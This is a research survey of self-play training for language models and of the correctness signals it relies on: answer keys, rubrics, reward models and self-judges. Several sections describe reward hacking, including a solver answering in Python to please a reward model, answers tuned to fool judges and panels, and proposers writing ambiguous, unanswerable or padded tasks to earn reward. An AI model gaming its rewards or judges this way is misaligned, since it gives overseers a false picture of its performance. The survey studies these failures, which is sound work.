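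The check can still pass a question with several correct answers. One proposer, given the answer "Otis Williams", wrote only "Temptations singer" as its question. Williams was prominent in the pages the proposer had found, so a checker could reach his name, but the Temptations have had many singers. In one attempt the solver answered David Ruffin, another member, which did not match the key, and in a second it answered Otis Williams, which did. A question like this can look moderately difficult when the solver is only guessing which singer is in the key.

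Unrelated pages are meant to expose such questions. If they include more biographies, for example, the earliest-born person may no longer be the one the proposer chose. But they are much less likely to include another singer from the same group. The check therefore shows that the proposer's pages lead to the answer, but not that every other answer is wrong.

Lu and colleagues accept that their check also discards some good questions, because they consider it more important to keep bad ones out. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, the share of questions that passed rose from almost zero to about half. *SearchMaster* (2026), a later system for training search agents, starts from unlabelled documents, so it does not need a list of answers. It filters out invalid questions before the solver tries them. A frozen verifier, a model that does not change during training, then judges the solver's answers.

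### Memory, guesses and wording

Hiding the document also changes what a question tests. The proposer can read the answer to "What is the diameter of the Moon?" in the document, but the solver has to remember it. A question like this can give no practice in reasoning even when its answer key is accurate. SPICE's prompts discourage such questions, and the eclipse example suggests that they become less common during training, but one example can't show how often the solver works out an answer it could have remembered.

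Multiple-choice questions also reward guessing. With four options, a solver that guesses at random gets two of eight attempts right on average, and at least one right about 90% of the time. Training then reinforces the reasoning behind the lucky guesses. The proposer's reward does little to discourage such questions, since two correct answers out of eight still earn it about 82% of the maximum. SPICE prompts the proposer to check that a student could not easily eliminate the wrong options, but Liu and colleagues do not report how well this works.

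Free-form questions avoid this problem, but a correct answer may be worded differently from the key. If the key is "Newton", an exact comparison will reject "Isaac Newton". SPICE's three-word limit makes such mismatches less likely, but it also restricts what the proposer can ask.

Yang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *SPELL*, address this problem for questions about long documents, where correct answers can differ widely in wording. Reliable human keys are also hard to get for such texts. On the extra-long multiple-choice tasks in one benchmark, LongBench-V2, people were right only 25.1% of the time, which is about what guessing would achieve. SPELL works as follows:

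1. The proposer reads a few documents from a larger set and writes a question with a reference answer.
2. The system discards the question if the model can answer it without any documents.
3. The solver receives the whole set, including documents that the proposer has not seen, and answers eight times.
4. An answer earns 1 if it contains the reference answer word for word. It also earns 1 if the same model, acting as a verifier, accepts it in more than half of eight separate judgments.

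The second step removes questions that test only memory, which suits SPELL's aim of teaching models to use documents. The fourth step lets correct paraphrases pass, but it also gives wrong answers two chances to pass. If the wording rule accepts 5% of wrong answers, the verifier accepts 10%, and their errors are independent, together they accept 14.5%. An answer that lists several candidates could satisfy the wording rule just by including the right one.

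The verifier learns from its own majority verdicts, so it could drift the same way a solver trained on votes could. To limit this, SPELL trains it mainly on cases where the majority agrees with the wording rule and uses only a sample of the others.

An answer key that is correct for the proposer's documents can also become wrong when the solver sees additional documents. For example, if the question asks who was born earliest, the additional documents may include someone born before the person in the key. A solver that names this person would be right but receive no reward.

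With inputs of up to 16,000 tokens, SPELL raised average scores on six long-document benchmarks by 13.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B, 14.4 for the 14-billion-parameter version and 9.1 for the 32-billion-parameter version. These gains come from the whole system, so they do not separately measure the accuracy of its answer keys or the verifier's contribution.

### Marking schemes drawn from text

Many tasks, such as giving health advice or writing a story, have no single answer that a proposer could extract. Huang, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Bootstrapping Post-training Signals for Open-ended Tasks*, have the model write a marking scheme, or rubric, based on a document. Their system, POP, uses one model throughout:

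1. The model reads a passage and writes a request along with a reference response.
2. Without the passage, it writes up to 32 responses to the request.
3. With the passage in view again, it writes a rubric of up to five weighted criteria. Where a criterion has a factual answer, the rubric includes that answer from the text.
4. It gives each response 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion and calculates a weighted average.
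5. Training makes the model more likely to write the highest-scoring response and less likely to write the lowest-scoring one. The system drops the pair if their lengths differ by more than 100 words.

POP raised the score of Qwen2.5-7B from 26.7% to 29.6% on 500 questions from HealthBench, a test of health advice with rubrics written by human experts. Training the model to imitate the reference responses lowered the score to 25.9%, and further pretraining on the same medical texts raised it only to 27.5%. The documents were thus more useful for comparing responses than as material to imitate. POP added less than one point to the score of the instruction-tuned version, which started at 40.4%.

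The paper also compares POP's rankings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model that wrote its own rubrics for the same requests and ranked the same responses. The rankings agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.34 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But POP trains only on the best and worst response to each request, and GPT-4o-mini agreed about which was better in 85.1% of those pairs. GPT-4o-mini can also be wrong, so these figures don't measure how accurate POP's rankings are.

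When the model wrote its rubrics without the passage, agreement was still 82.0%, so most of the agreement came from comparing the two extremes and the document added only about three points. Without the passage at this stage, the HealthBench score was about 29%, within one standard error of the full system's 29.6%. Removing the documents from every stage lowered the score further. In this experiment, documents seem to have helped more by supplying good requests than by improving the marking.

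The content of the rubrics may explain why. Only 22% of the criteria concerned accuracy, while 25% concerned relevance and 18% clarity, both of which a model can judge without the document. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly argues that rubrics models write from their own knowledge favour general qualities such as clarity over the facts that matter for the task. Giving the model a document does not reliably fix this. In *SCOPE* (2026), another system that trains on its own rubrics, the rubrics that a 4-billion-parameter model wrote often left out the document's specific facts, so any response that stayed on topic could meet them.

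## Reward models and model judges as the answer key

Even with a rubric drawn from a document, a model still has to read each response and decide how well it meets the criteria. Many self-play systems rely on a model's reading alone, with no document behind it. They use three kinds of marker:

- A reward model gives an answer a score, which it learns to do from pairs of answers to the same task, one labelled better than the other.
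- A reference-free judge is a language model that reads the task and the answer, but has no correct answer to compare it with, and writes a verdict.
- A judge that solves first works out its own answer and accepts the solver's only if the two match.

Suppose the solver misreads the digit problem and answers 100, with neatly presented working. A reward model may score this highly because it resembles answers that people preferred. A reference-free judge may follow the working and accept the answer. A judge that solves the problem itself first will get 44 and reject 100, unless it misreads the problem in the same way.

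A reward model's scores only have meaning relative to each other. Under the usual Bradley–Terry model, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Adding ten points to every score would not change these chances, so no particular score means "correct".

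### Self-rewarding and self-play

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write answers and judge them. They argued that human performance limits a reward model trained on human preferences, and that a frozen reward model cannot improve along with the model it is used to train. In each round, the model wrote several responses to a prompt and scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses became a training pair. The model was then trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, relative to a frozen copy of the model.

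After three rounds of training, Llama 2 70B, a much larger model than most in this field, outperformed several commercial systems of the time, including an early GPT-4, on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model to compare responses to everyday requests. The trained model also became a better judge. It had first learned to judge from responses that people had ranked, so the method still started with some human labels. It worked better for general instructions than for maths. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that existing self-rewarding methods performed poorly in maths.

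*Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025) added a proposer. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, acted as both proposer and solver. A reward model scored the solver's answers, and the proposer received a higher reward when those scores were low.

With an early reward model, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python, even when code was clearly no help. Training against that model raised the measured reward but not the AlpacaEval scores. Kuba and colleagues switched to Skywork-Reward-V2, which they found much more reliable. They also added a second score from a frozen copy of the starting model, which gives one point for each of seven criteria. Two concern the clarity of the task, and the rest concern whether the response is complete, readable and likely to please the user, but not whether it is true. In one published sample, the solver said the pressure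 100 metres under water is about 1,000 times that at sea level, but the correct figure is about 11 times.

GPT-4o then compared the trained models with the original on AlpacaEval. Against itself, the original would win about a third of comparisons and tie another third. Self-play raised the win rate to 40.6%, close to the 40.9% from training on an existing set of instructions. When self-play followed that training, the win rate was 43.1% with the second score and 40.0% without it. The increase from 40.9% to 43.1% is about 18 more wins on 805 requests, 14 of them on a set of 80 conversational questions.

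### Over-optimising a reward model

The switch to Python is an example of reward over-optimisation, in which further training against an imperfect reward makes the true result worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, before language-model self-play became common. Because human ratings were too expensive, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, called the gold model, in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy models on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of responses, then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

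The gold score first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score after picking the best of n responses followed the formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here α sets how fast the score rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation pulls it down. The score peaks at d = α ÷ 2β and returns to its starting value at twice that d, α ÷ β. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5 and falls to zero at d = 5. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the second d.

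Larger proxies and more comparisons generally gave higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A KL penalty affected the gold score in the same way as stopping early.

Picking the answers that a proxy scores highest favors answers whose scores are inflated by chance, which explains part of the pattern. If the proxy's score is the true score plus equally variable random noise, half of any measured gain is noise. The true score would still rise in that case, but more slowly than the proxy's score. For it to fall, there must be another cause, such as a type of answer that the proxy consistently overrates.

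DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how much improvement a given amount of preference data can support. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. Both their theory and their measurements point to the same approximate rule, in which M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and K is the KL divergence that training may use:

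largest true gain ∝ √(the smaller of log M and K)

More data therefore helps very slowly. Over the range Aouad and colleagues tested, M grows from 600 to 300,000 but √(log M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6. The useful amount of optimisation grows no faster than log M, and beyond that amount a run risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. This is a problem for self-play with a frozen reward model, because M stays fixed while every round tends to move the solver further from its starting point. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted existing samples and did not train a solver, so their rule gives a reason to expect a limit in self-play but doesn't show where it is.

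### Doing without a judge, or training one

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, tried to avoid the ceiling by removing the judge. Their system is meant for open-ended requests such as advice and writing:

1. The proposer writes a request and a short hint.
2. The solver answers once without the hint and once with it.
3. DPO trains the solver to prefer the hinted answer when it sees only the request.

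The proposer's main reward, called Hint-δ, measures how much the hint lowers the probability the solver assigns to the answer it gave without the hint. For each token of that answer, the system subtracts the log probability with the hint from the log probability without it, then averages over the tokens. If every token had a probability of 0.50 without the hint and 0.45 with it, Hint-δ would be about 0.11. Huang and colleagues treat a high value as a sign that the request was hard and the hint informative.

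A misleading hint can also produce a high Hint-δ. If the solver correctly answers 44 to the digit problem and the hint tells it to add the digits before squaring, the hinted answer will probably be 100, and DPO will train the solver to prefer it. The paper's theoretical guarantee requires the hinted answer to be better in most pairs, but the system cannot check this. To limit some kinds of gaming, the system reduces the proposer's reward for long hints and near-duplicate requests. It also trains the solver only on the half of the pairs with the lowest Hint-δ, partly because a hint with a large effect is more likely to have revealed the answer.

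The gains after two rounds were small. The average of seven scores, four of them from one instruction-following test, rose from 34.0 to 35.4 for Qwen3-8B-Base and from 42.8 to 43.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On AlpacaEval, the only open-ended benchmark in the set, Llama rose from 24.1% to 27.9%, but Qwen fell from 8.9% to 8.5%.

Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, kept the judge and trained it alongside the proposer and solver. It begins as a Skywork reward model with 8 billion parameters. After each round it learns from new pairs of answers, and the way the answers were produced determines which one counts as better:

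- The solver's answer counts as better than the proposer's answer to the same task, because only the solver trains on answering well.
- An answer assembled from solutions to smaller subtasks counts as better than one the solver wrote in a single attempt.

These labels do not depend on the judge's own scores, so they cannot simply reinforce its existing preferences, but they can still be wrong. When Chu and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 compare the answers in each pair, it preferred the assembled answer only 21.1% of the time in the first round, so most of those labels were probably backwards. The assembled answer's win rate passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%. The solver's answer beat the proposer's 87.9% of the time at first and about 66% later.

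The table gives average scores for Qwen3-4B-Base on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

| Version | Checkable tasks | Open-ended tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.9 | 9.6 |
| Frozen judge | 52.7 | 16.4 |
| Judge trained without assembled answers | 53.2 | 18.7 |
| Full J-Zero | 54.4 | 20.8 |

The version with a frozen judge kept pace with the full system for three rounds and then levelled off, perhaps because the solver had learned all it could from that judge. The full system was still improving after ten rounds. Even so, the frozen reward model accounts for 7.8 of the 9.5 points gained on checkable tasks and 6.8 of the 11.2 gained on open-ended ones. Chu and colleagues also used benchmark scores to decide when to stop training each method. This helps avoid a late decline but requires the labelled tests that self-play is supposed to do without.

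J-Zero's title promises self-evolution "from Zero Data", but this refers to the tasks. The systems differ in how much they depend on human preferences:

| System | What rewards the solver | Where human preferences enter |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rewarding models | The model's own verdicts | Ranked responses in the starting data |
| Language Self-Play | A Skywork reward model and a self-score | The reward model's training data |
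| G-Zero | Preference for hinted answers | Only through the starting model, if it was already tuned on them |
| J-Zero | A Skywork reward model that keeps learning | The reward model's original training data |

### When the judge and the solver share weights

J-Zero's judge is a separate network, but a self-rewarding model judges its own answers, so training the solver also changes the judge, and not necessarily for the better. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* by corrupting some of the verdicts that Llama-3.1-8B gave on its own answers to safety-related prompts. GPT-5 supplied reference verdicts.

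The model's verdicts initially matched GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and three rounds of training raised the quality of its answers from 89.9% to 92.2%. When small amounts of corruption lowered the initial agreement to about 81%, quality barely changed with training, and at 72.1% it fell by 13.3 points.

Most of that loss came from the changing judge. Zhu and colleagues repeated the experiment with a judge that stayed frozen after the first update. At 72.1% initial agreement, quality fell by a further 12.8 points with the changing judge and by only 0.1 with the frozen one. This fits the earlier finding by Rad, Filom and colleagues that moderate random errors in a checker slow learning without reversing it, since their analysis assumed that the checker's error rates stay fixed. It also suggests why J-Zero could benefit from updating its judge, which learns from labels that its own scores do not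 determine.

### Convincing wrong answers

Training can find errors already present in a judge's verdicts, so researchers need not plant them. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, studied this with Qwen3-4B, which answered grade-school maths questions from the GSM8K dataset and judged its own answers without a reference answer. There was no proposer. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 questions, and DPO trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted as judge over those it had rejected. Zhou then compared the model's verdicts with the correct answers on 1,319 test questions, and did not use this comparison in training.

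The solver had to reply in a fixed format with extended reasoning switched off, a setup meant to keep its accuracy low. Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge marked correct rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were actually correct went from 21% to 20%. In longer runs of five rounds, the judge's pass rate stayed near 90% and true accuracy remained about the same.

A control experiment suggests that the judge's reward caused the gap between the pass rate and accuracy to widen. When Zhou trained with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 0.14 and accuracy did not improve. When Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded answers that exactly matched the correct one, accuracy rose by 0.03 and the gap changed by less than 0.01.

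The judge shared the solver's weights, so it could have become more lenient, but the answers had also changed. When Zhou used the original, untrained judge throughout, the share of wrong answers it accepted still rose from 65% to 89%. The wrong answers accepted after training were shorter on average and cleanly laid out, with arithmetic mistakes.

Judges that were not used in training also accepted wrong answers from the solver. The table shows the percentage of these answers that each judge accepted in one run.

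| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the solver's own model | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

In this run, the panel accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Its acceptance rate for correct answers was only 8.6 points higher, so it rejected more than a third of them. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers.

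### How large the gap can get

The gap between what a judge reports and the truth follows from the earlier formula for reported accuracy. Replacing the true-positive rate with 1 minus the false-negative rate (the share of correct answers that the judge rejects) and subtracting the true accuracy from both sides gives:

gap = (1 − accuracy) × false-positive rate − accuracy × false-negative rate

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Before training, the solver's accuracy was 0.209, and in the run shown in the table the judge accepted 65.1% of wrong answers and rejected 3.6% of correct ones:

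gap = 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 ≈ 0.515 − 0.008 = 0.507

After training, the false-positive rate was 0.906 and the gap about 0.72, close to the three-run average of 0.735. So about 70% of the final gap existed before training. The judge was a poor answer key for this solver from the start, and became a worse one as the solver was optimised against it.

Since the false-positive rate cannot exceed 1, the gap cannot exceed 1 − accuracy. The ceiling here was 0.791, and training came close to it. When the solver could reason normally, its accuracy on a related set of questions was 0.836, which lowered the ceiling to 0.164. In a single run of that experiment, the gap was only 0.086. The judge was still unreliable after training, accepting 54% of wrong answers, but the solver gave far fewer of them.

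The main limit on the headline result is that the wrong answers were produced artificially, by switching off reasoning. Hard tasks, however, produce wrong answers even with normal reasoning. When Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B reason normally and write programs for recent problems from LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, its accuracy was 0.30 and the gap was already 0.275 without any training. Choosing the program that the judge rated highest out of 16 raised the gap, counted slightly differently, from 0.20 to 0.59, while the share of chosen programs that passed hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%. A self-play proposer that looks for tasks the solver often fails would keep the solver in the low-accuracy range where this gap appears.

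The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and the results varied between runs. With Gemma-3-12B as both solver and judge, the pass rate rose sharply in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two.

### Why a panel shares the blind spot

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each accept half of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent, all three would accept a given wrong answer 12.5% of the time.

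Now suppose that half of the wrong answers look convincing, and each judge accepts 90% of the convincing ones and 10% of the rest. Each judge still accepts half of the wrong answers, but all three accept 0.9³ = 72.9% of the convincing ones and almost none of the others. The panel therefore accepts about 36% of all wrong answers. If training then makes every wrong answer convincing, the panel accepts 72.9%. Requiring only two votes would raise this to 97.2%.

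Zhou proves that if every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible the answer is, the same is true of any panel whose rule never counts an extra acceptance against an answer. Such rules include unanimity, majority voting and many weighted votes. A stricter panel can accept fewer wrong answers, but it also rejects more correct ones, and the solver can still raise its reward by becoming more persuasive.

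The judges' errors overlapped, as expected from this argument. After training, all three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, compared with about 497 if they had erred independently at their measured rates.

When Zhou used the panel in training and rewarded only answers that all three judges accepted, accuracy did not improve, and the share of wrong answers that passed the panel rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

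### Committing to an answer first

The judge, Qwen3-4B, solved 93% of these problems on its own, yet it approved wrong answers when shown them. Even when told to recompute the solution and reject when uncertain, it accepted 71.9% of the trained solver's wrong answers.

Zhou then required the judge to write "My answer:" and its own result before comparing, and counted the solver's answer as accepted only if it matched that result. The judge could still see the solver's answer. The false-positive rate fell from 0.719 to 0.012, or roughly one wrong answer accepted in the 128-question sample. Hiding the solver's answer gave about the same rate on the full test set, and the judge still accepted 97% of correct answers.

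The remedy works because a judge that has its own answer can accept a wrong one only if it made the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore cannot exceed its own error rate on those problems, which was about 0.07. Under the recompute instruction, the false-positive rate was 0.719, about ten times that limit, so the judge cannot have been solving the problems independently. The solver's answer probably influenced the judge's.

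The judge is likewise limited by what it can solve. On the coding problems, committing first reduced the gap from 0.38 to 0.23 for an 8-billion-parameter judge choosing among 16 programs, but increased it from 0.59 to 0.64 for the 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

The GSM8K experiment was unusually favourable because the model could solve 93% of the problems as a judge, but only about 20% as a solver without extended reasoning. In ordinary self-play, both roles would normally reason equally well. Having the judge commit to an answer first would then amount to comparing two rollouts from the same model, which is as exposed to shared mistakes as a majority vote.

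The judge that solved each problem without seeing the solver's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers when it was used as the training reward in three runs. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed about the same. This method also needs a final answer that a program can match exactly, which rules out most of the open-ended tasks that led researchers to use judges.

### When checking is easy

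A judge can check some answers directly, without solving the problem. In the Countdown puzzle, the solver combines given numbers to reach a target. With 4, 6 and 25 and a target of 94, one solution is 25 × 4 − 6, which takes only one multiplication and one subtraction to check. In GSM8K, by contrast, checking a final answer usually means working through the whole problem again.

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, with each model judging its own solutions. The judge's accuracy fell around step 200 as the solver began to exploit its mistakes, then recovered and settled above 50%. The true success rate kept rising throughout. Both models did much better this way than when rewarded for confidence, which mainly sharpens the preferences a model already has.

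The result shows that errors in the verdicts need not build up until training collapses, even when the judge is right little more than half the time. It does not show that self-verification is accurate, even on easy checks, because such a judge still makes many mistakes. A short program could check Countdown perfectly, so the method would be more useful for tasks where a model can easily check an answer but a programmer cannot write the check.

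The judge also has to follow its instructions. Qwen3-1.7B-Base learned with only one of two verification prompts. The instruction-tuned version learned with both, improving from just over 60% to more than 80%.

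## How the task proposer exploits a weak correctness signal

Most self-play systems reward the proposer based on how often the solver succeeds, and the correctness signal determines what counts as success. Errors in the signal therefore also change which questions the proposer learns to write. Even with an accurate signal, a question can earn the proposer a high reward and still teach the solver very little.

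### Three reward formulas

With p as the pass rate and a as the agreement share, three widely used rewards are:

- Absolute Zero: 1 − p, or 0 if p is exactly 0 or 1
- R-Zero: 1 − 2 × |a − ½|, minus a penalty for repetition
- SPICE: exp(−(p(1 − p) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

In SPICE, p(1 − p) is the variance of the solver's results, where a match with the answer key counts as 1 and a miss as 0. The variance peaks at 0.25, when half the answers match. The table applies the formulas to a question with a correct key and eight attempts.

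| Correct answers out of 8 | Absolute Zero | SPICE | R-Zero, before the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.37 | 0.25 to 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.125 | 0.37 | 0.25 |

R-Zero's column contains ranges because its reward depends on how many answers agree, not how many are correct. If one answer in eight is correct, the question earns 0.25 when the other seven are all the same wrong answer, and 1 when only four of them agree and the rest differ.

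Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most in Absolute Zero, although the formula gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right just once. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because the proposer cannot arrange for exactly one success. With eight attempts, a task with a true pass rate of p earns (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸ on average, which is highest, at about 0.65, when p is about 26%.

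For SPICE, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with four different proposer rewards. The threshold reward in the table gives 1 to any question the solver gets right sometimes but not always. The last column shows the overall average, recalculated from the seven maths and four general benchmarks.

| Proposer reward | Maths | General | Overall, as printed | Overall, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
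| Absolute Zero | 48.2 | 30.8 | 40.7 | 41.9 |
| Threshold | 48.6 | 31.6 | 41.4 | 42.4 |
| R-Zero | 50.0 | 33.9 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| SPICE | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 | 44.9 |

The order is the same either way, and rewards that peak at one half did best. But SPICE's lead over R-Zero's formula shrinks to 0.8 points, less than the difference between two scores the paper gives for SPICE itself. The first row is also doubtful, because its general and printed overall scores are identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the complete Absolute Zero system, which trains on code.

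### What the formulas would reward

Some weaknesses follow from the formulas alone, whether or not a proposer ever finds them.

R-Zero rewards an ambiguous question most when the solver's answers split evenly between its readings. If the proposer asks, "How many whole numbers are there between 1 and 10?", half of the solver's answers may be 8 and half 10, because the question doesn't say whether to include 1 and 10. The question then also passes R-Zero's admission filter, and the solver trains on whichever answer got the most votes.

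Absolute Zero computes its answers by running code, so pointless questions are a bigger problem than ambiguous ones. For example, the proposer could write a program that puts a long number through a hundred steps of arbitrary arithmetic and returns one of four letters. A solver that guesses would be right a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the pass rate that gives the proposer the highest average reward. Every answer key would be correct, but the solver would learn nothing it could use elsewhere.

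SPICE can give a high reward to a question whose answer key is wrong. If the solver's answers split evenly between the right answer and the wrong one in the key, the question gets a reward of 1. More generally, when the solver gives only two different answers, swapping the key from one to the other changes the pass rate from p to 1 − p but doesn't change the variance, so the reward contains no information about which answer is right. Absolute Zero's formula would do worse with an unreliable key, since it gives a reward of 0.875 to a broken task whose wrong key matches one in eight of the solver's answers.

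This affects the evidence that SPICE's questions became harder. Liu and colleagues gave a solver saved at step 200 questions from later versions of the proposer, and its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. Harder questions could explain the fall, but so could a growing share of wrong answer keys. In the reverse test, the pass rate of later solvers on questions from the step-200 proposer rose to 85%, so most of those earlier keys were probably right.

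### Questions without an answer

Published examples show that proposers do write defective questions. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, print fifteen questions to illustrate how R-Zero's proposer develops over five rounds. They present them as increasingly sophisticated, but at least three have no answer:

- A question from the first round asks for the smallest n such that n² has twice as many divisors as n. A square always has an odd number of divisors, and twice a whole number is even.
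- One from the third round depends on the number of sequences in which k times the kth term is always a perfect square. There are infinitely many, since the first term can be any square.
- One from the fifth round invents "super-divisible" numbers. Dividing φ(n), a standard function of n, by any divisor of n must leave a prime remainder. But 1 divides every number and always leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime.

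A majority vote would still give each of these questions a label. Another of the paper's examples is ambiguous. A mayor gives each of 20 houses "a unique color" from a palette of 10, with no two neighbours alike. Read literally, every house needs a different colour, which is impossible with only 10. If "unique" just means that each house has a single colour, there are 10 × 9¹⁹ ways to colour the houses.

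These examples show that questions can look more advanced from round to round without being answerable. The examples are not a random sample, so they cannot be used to estimate how common such questions are. Without the solver's votes, we also cannot tell how much reward these questions earned.

### Repetition that the penalty misses

R-Zero uses a repetition penalty to discourage its proposer from writing many similar questions. It groups the questions in a batch by BLEU, a measure of shared words and phrases, and lowers each question's reward by its group's share of the batch.

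Even after the deduction, repeating a question can earn the proposer more than writing a new one. Suppose 30 questions in a batch of 100 are near-copies of each other, and each splits the solver's votes evenly. Each earns 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. A question unlike any other in the batch, on which 80% of the answers agree, earns only 0.40 − 0.01 = 0.39.

The penalty still helps. When Huang and colleagues removed it from R-Zero, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from 49.1 to 45.8 in maths and from 31.2 to 28.7 in general reasoning. Removing the admission filter lowered the maths score by less. By contrast, Zhao and colleagues saw no significant difference when they added rewards for varied programs to Absolute Zero, whose proposer is already shown examples of earlier programs and told to write something different.

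Li and colleagues found that R-Zero's questions became more repetitive while the penalty was falling, and they identify two causes. The penalty compares questions only within one batch, so the proposer can return to an old question in a later round. It also compares wording, so it can miss questions that are worded differently but need the same method. In one example, the proposer asked in three rounds, with slightly different wording each time, how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent.

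To measure the repetition, Li and colleagues had GPT-4o compare each new question with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds. The share it labelled duplicates rose from 71% to 84%. These figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to choose "duplicate" when in doubt and to count two problems as duplicates if, for example, both need the quadratic formula. The collection of earlier questions also grows every round, which makes a close match more likely even if the proposer stays the same. A more informative comparison is with their own system, R-Diverse, whose share of duplicates fell from 59% to 53% under the same instructions.

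R-Diverse compares methods instead of wording:

1. A coding model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral names such as x and n1. A puzzle about chickens and rabbits and one about cars and motorcycles then produce nearly the same program.
2. A second model turns each program into a list of numbers, so that the system can calculate how similar two programs are.
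3. The proposer loses reward if a question is too similar to the closest one from earlier rounds, or to all earlier questions on average.
4. The solver trains on a mixture in which 30% of the questions come from earlier rounds.

On Qwen3-4B-Base, R-Diverse's average maths score rose in every round, from 42.6 before training to 52.6 after five rounds. R-Zero's average peaked at 49.1 after three rounds and fell to 42.9 after five, close to its starting score. R-Diverse reached 49.6 without the memory of earlier rounds and 50.5 without the comparison of methods.

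R-Diverse still takes its answer keys from majority votes, so wrong labels may have contributed to R-Zero's decline but were probably not its only cause. Questions from earlier rounds are easier and probably have more accurate labels, so mixing them in could have improved the labels as well as the variety. Removing only these earlier questions lowered the score by 1.4 points.

None of this ensures that a question can be answered. The coding model is instructed to guess the intended meaning of a flawed question and write a program for that, so an impossible question can count as new.

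### Pointless theorems with valid proofs

A proposer can drift towards useless tasks even when the correctness signal accepts no invalid answers. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied this with Lean theorems in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. Their system, Self-Guided Self-Play, tries to prove as many of 3,323 target theorems as possible. It adds a third role, the guide, which scores the proposer's tasks. All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, but each has its own copy of the weights.

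1. For each target that the solver has not yet proved, the proposer writes a related but simpler theorem.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target and every new theorem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. Each new theorem gets a difficulty score of 1 minus its pass rate. The score is zero if no attempt succeeded, or if the pass rate is among the highest 30% in the batch.
4. The guide, which does not change during training, scores how relevant the theorem is to its target and how simply it is stated.
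5. The proposer's reward is the difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score.

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the proposer began to write theorems with long conclusions that joined many alternatives, as in "A or B or C". The share of such theorems rose to over 80%, compared with less than 10% in the target set, and conclusions grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions. Proving any one alternative proves the whole statement, so adding alternatives probably made theorems harder mainly by hiding the part that could be proved.

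This version also produced far more theorems that the solver could prove and train on, but the solver proved fewer of the targets. Training would have seemed to be going better if judged by the number of valid, solvable tasks.

The effect on the final result was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to the share of targets proved and estimated that it would level off at 67.1% with the guide and 65.5% without it. They advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, because leaving out some of the data changes the estimates by about that much. But the version with the guide was ahead throughout training.

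Showing the proposer the unproved targets mattered more. Without the targets or the guide, self-play did no better than training the solver on the targets alone. A proposer that saw the targets but was never trained helped somewhat, until the solver had learned most of what that proposer could write. Training the proposer on difficulty alone worked better, even though its theorems degenerated.

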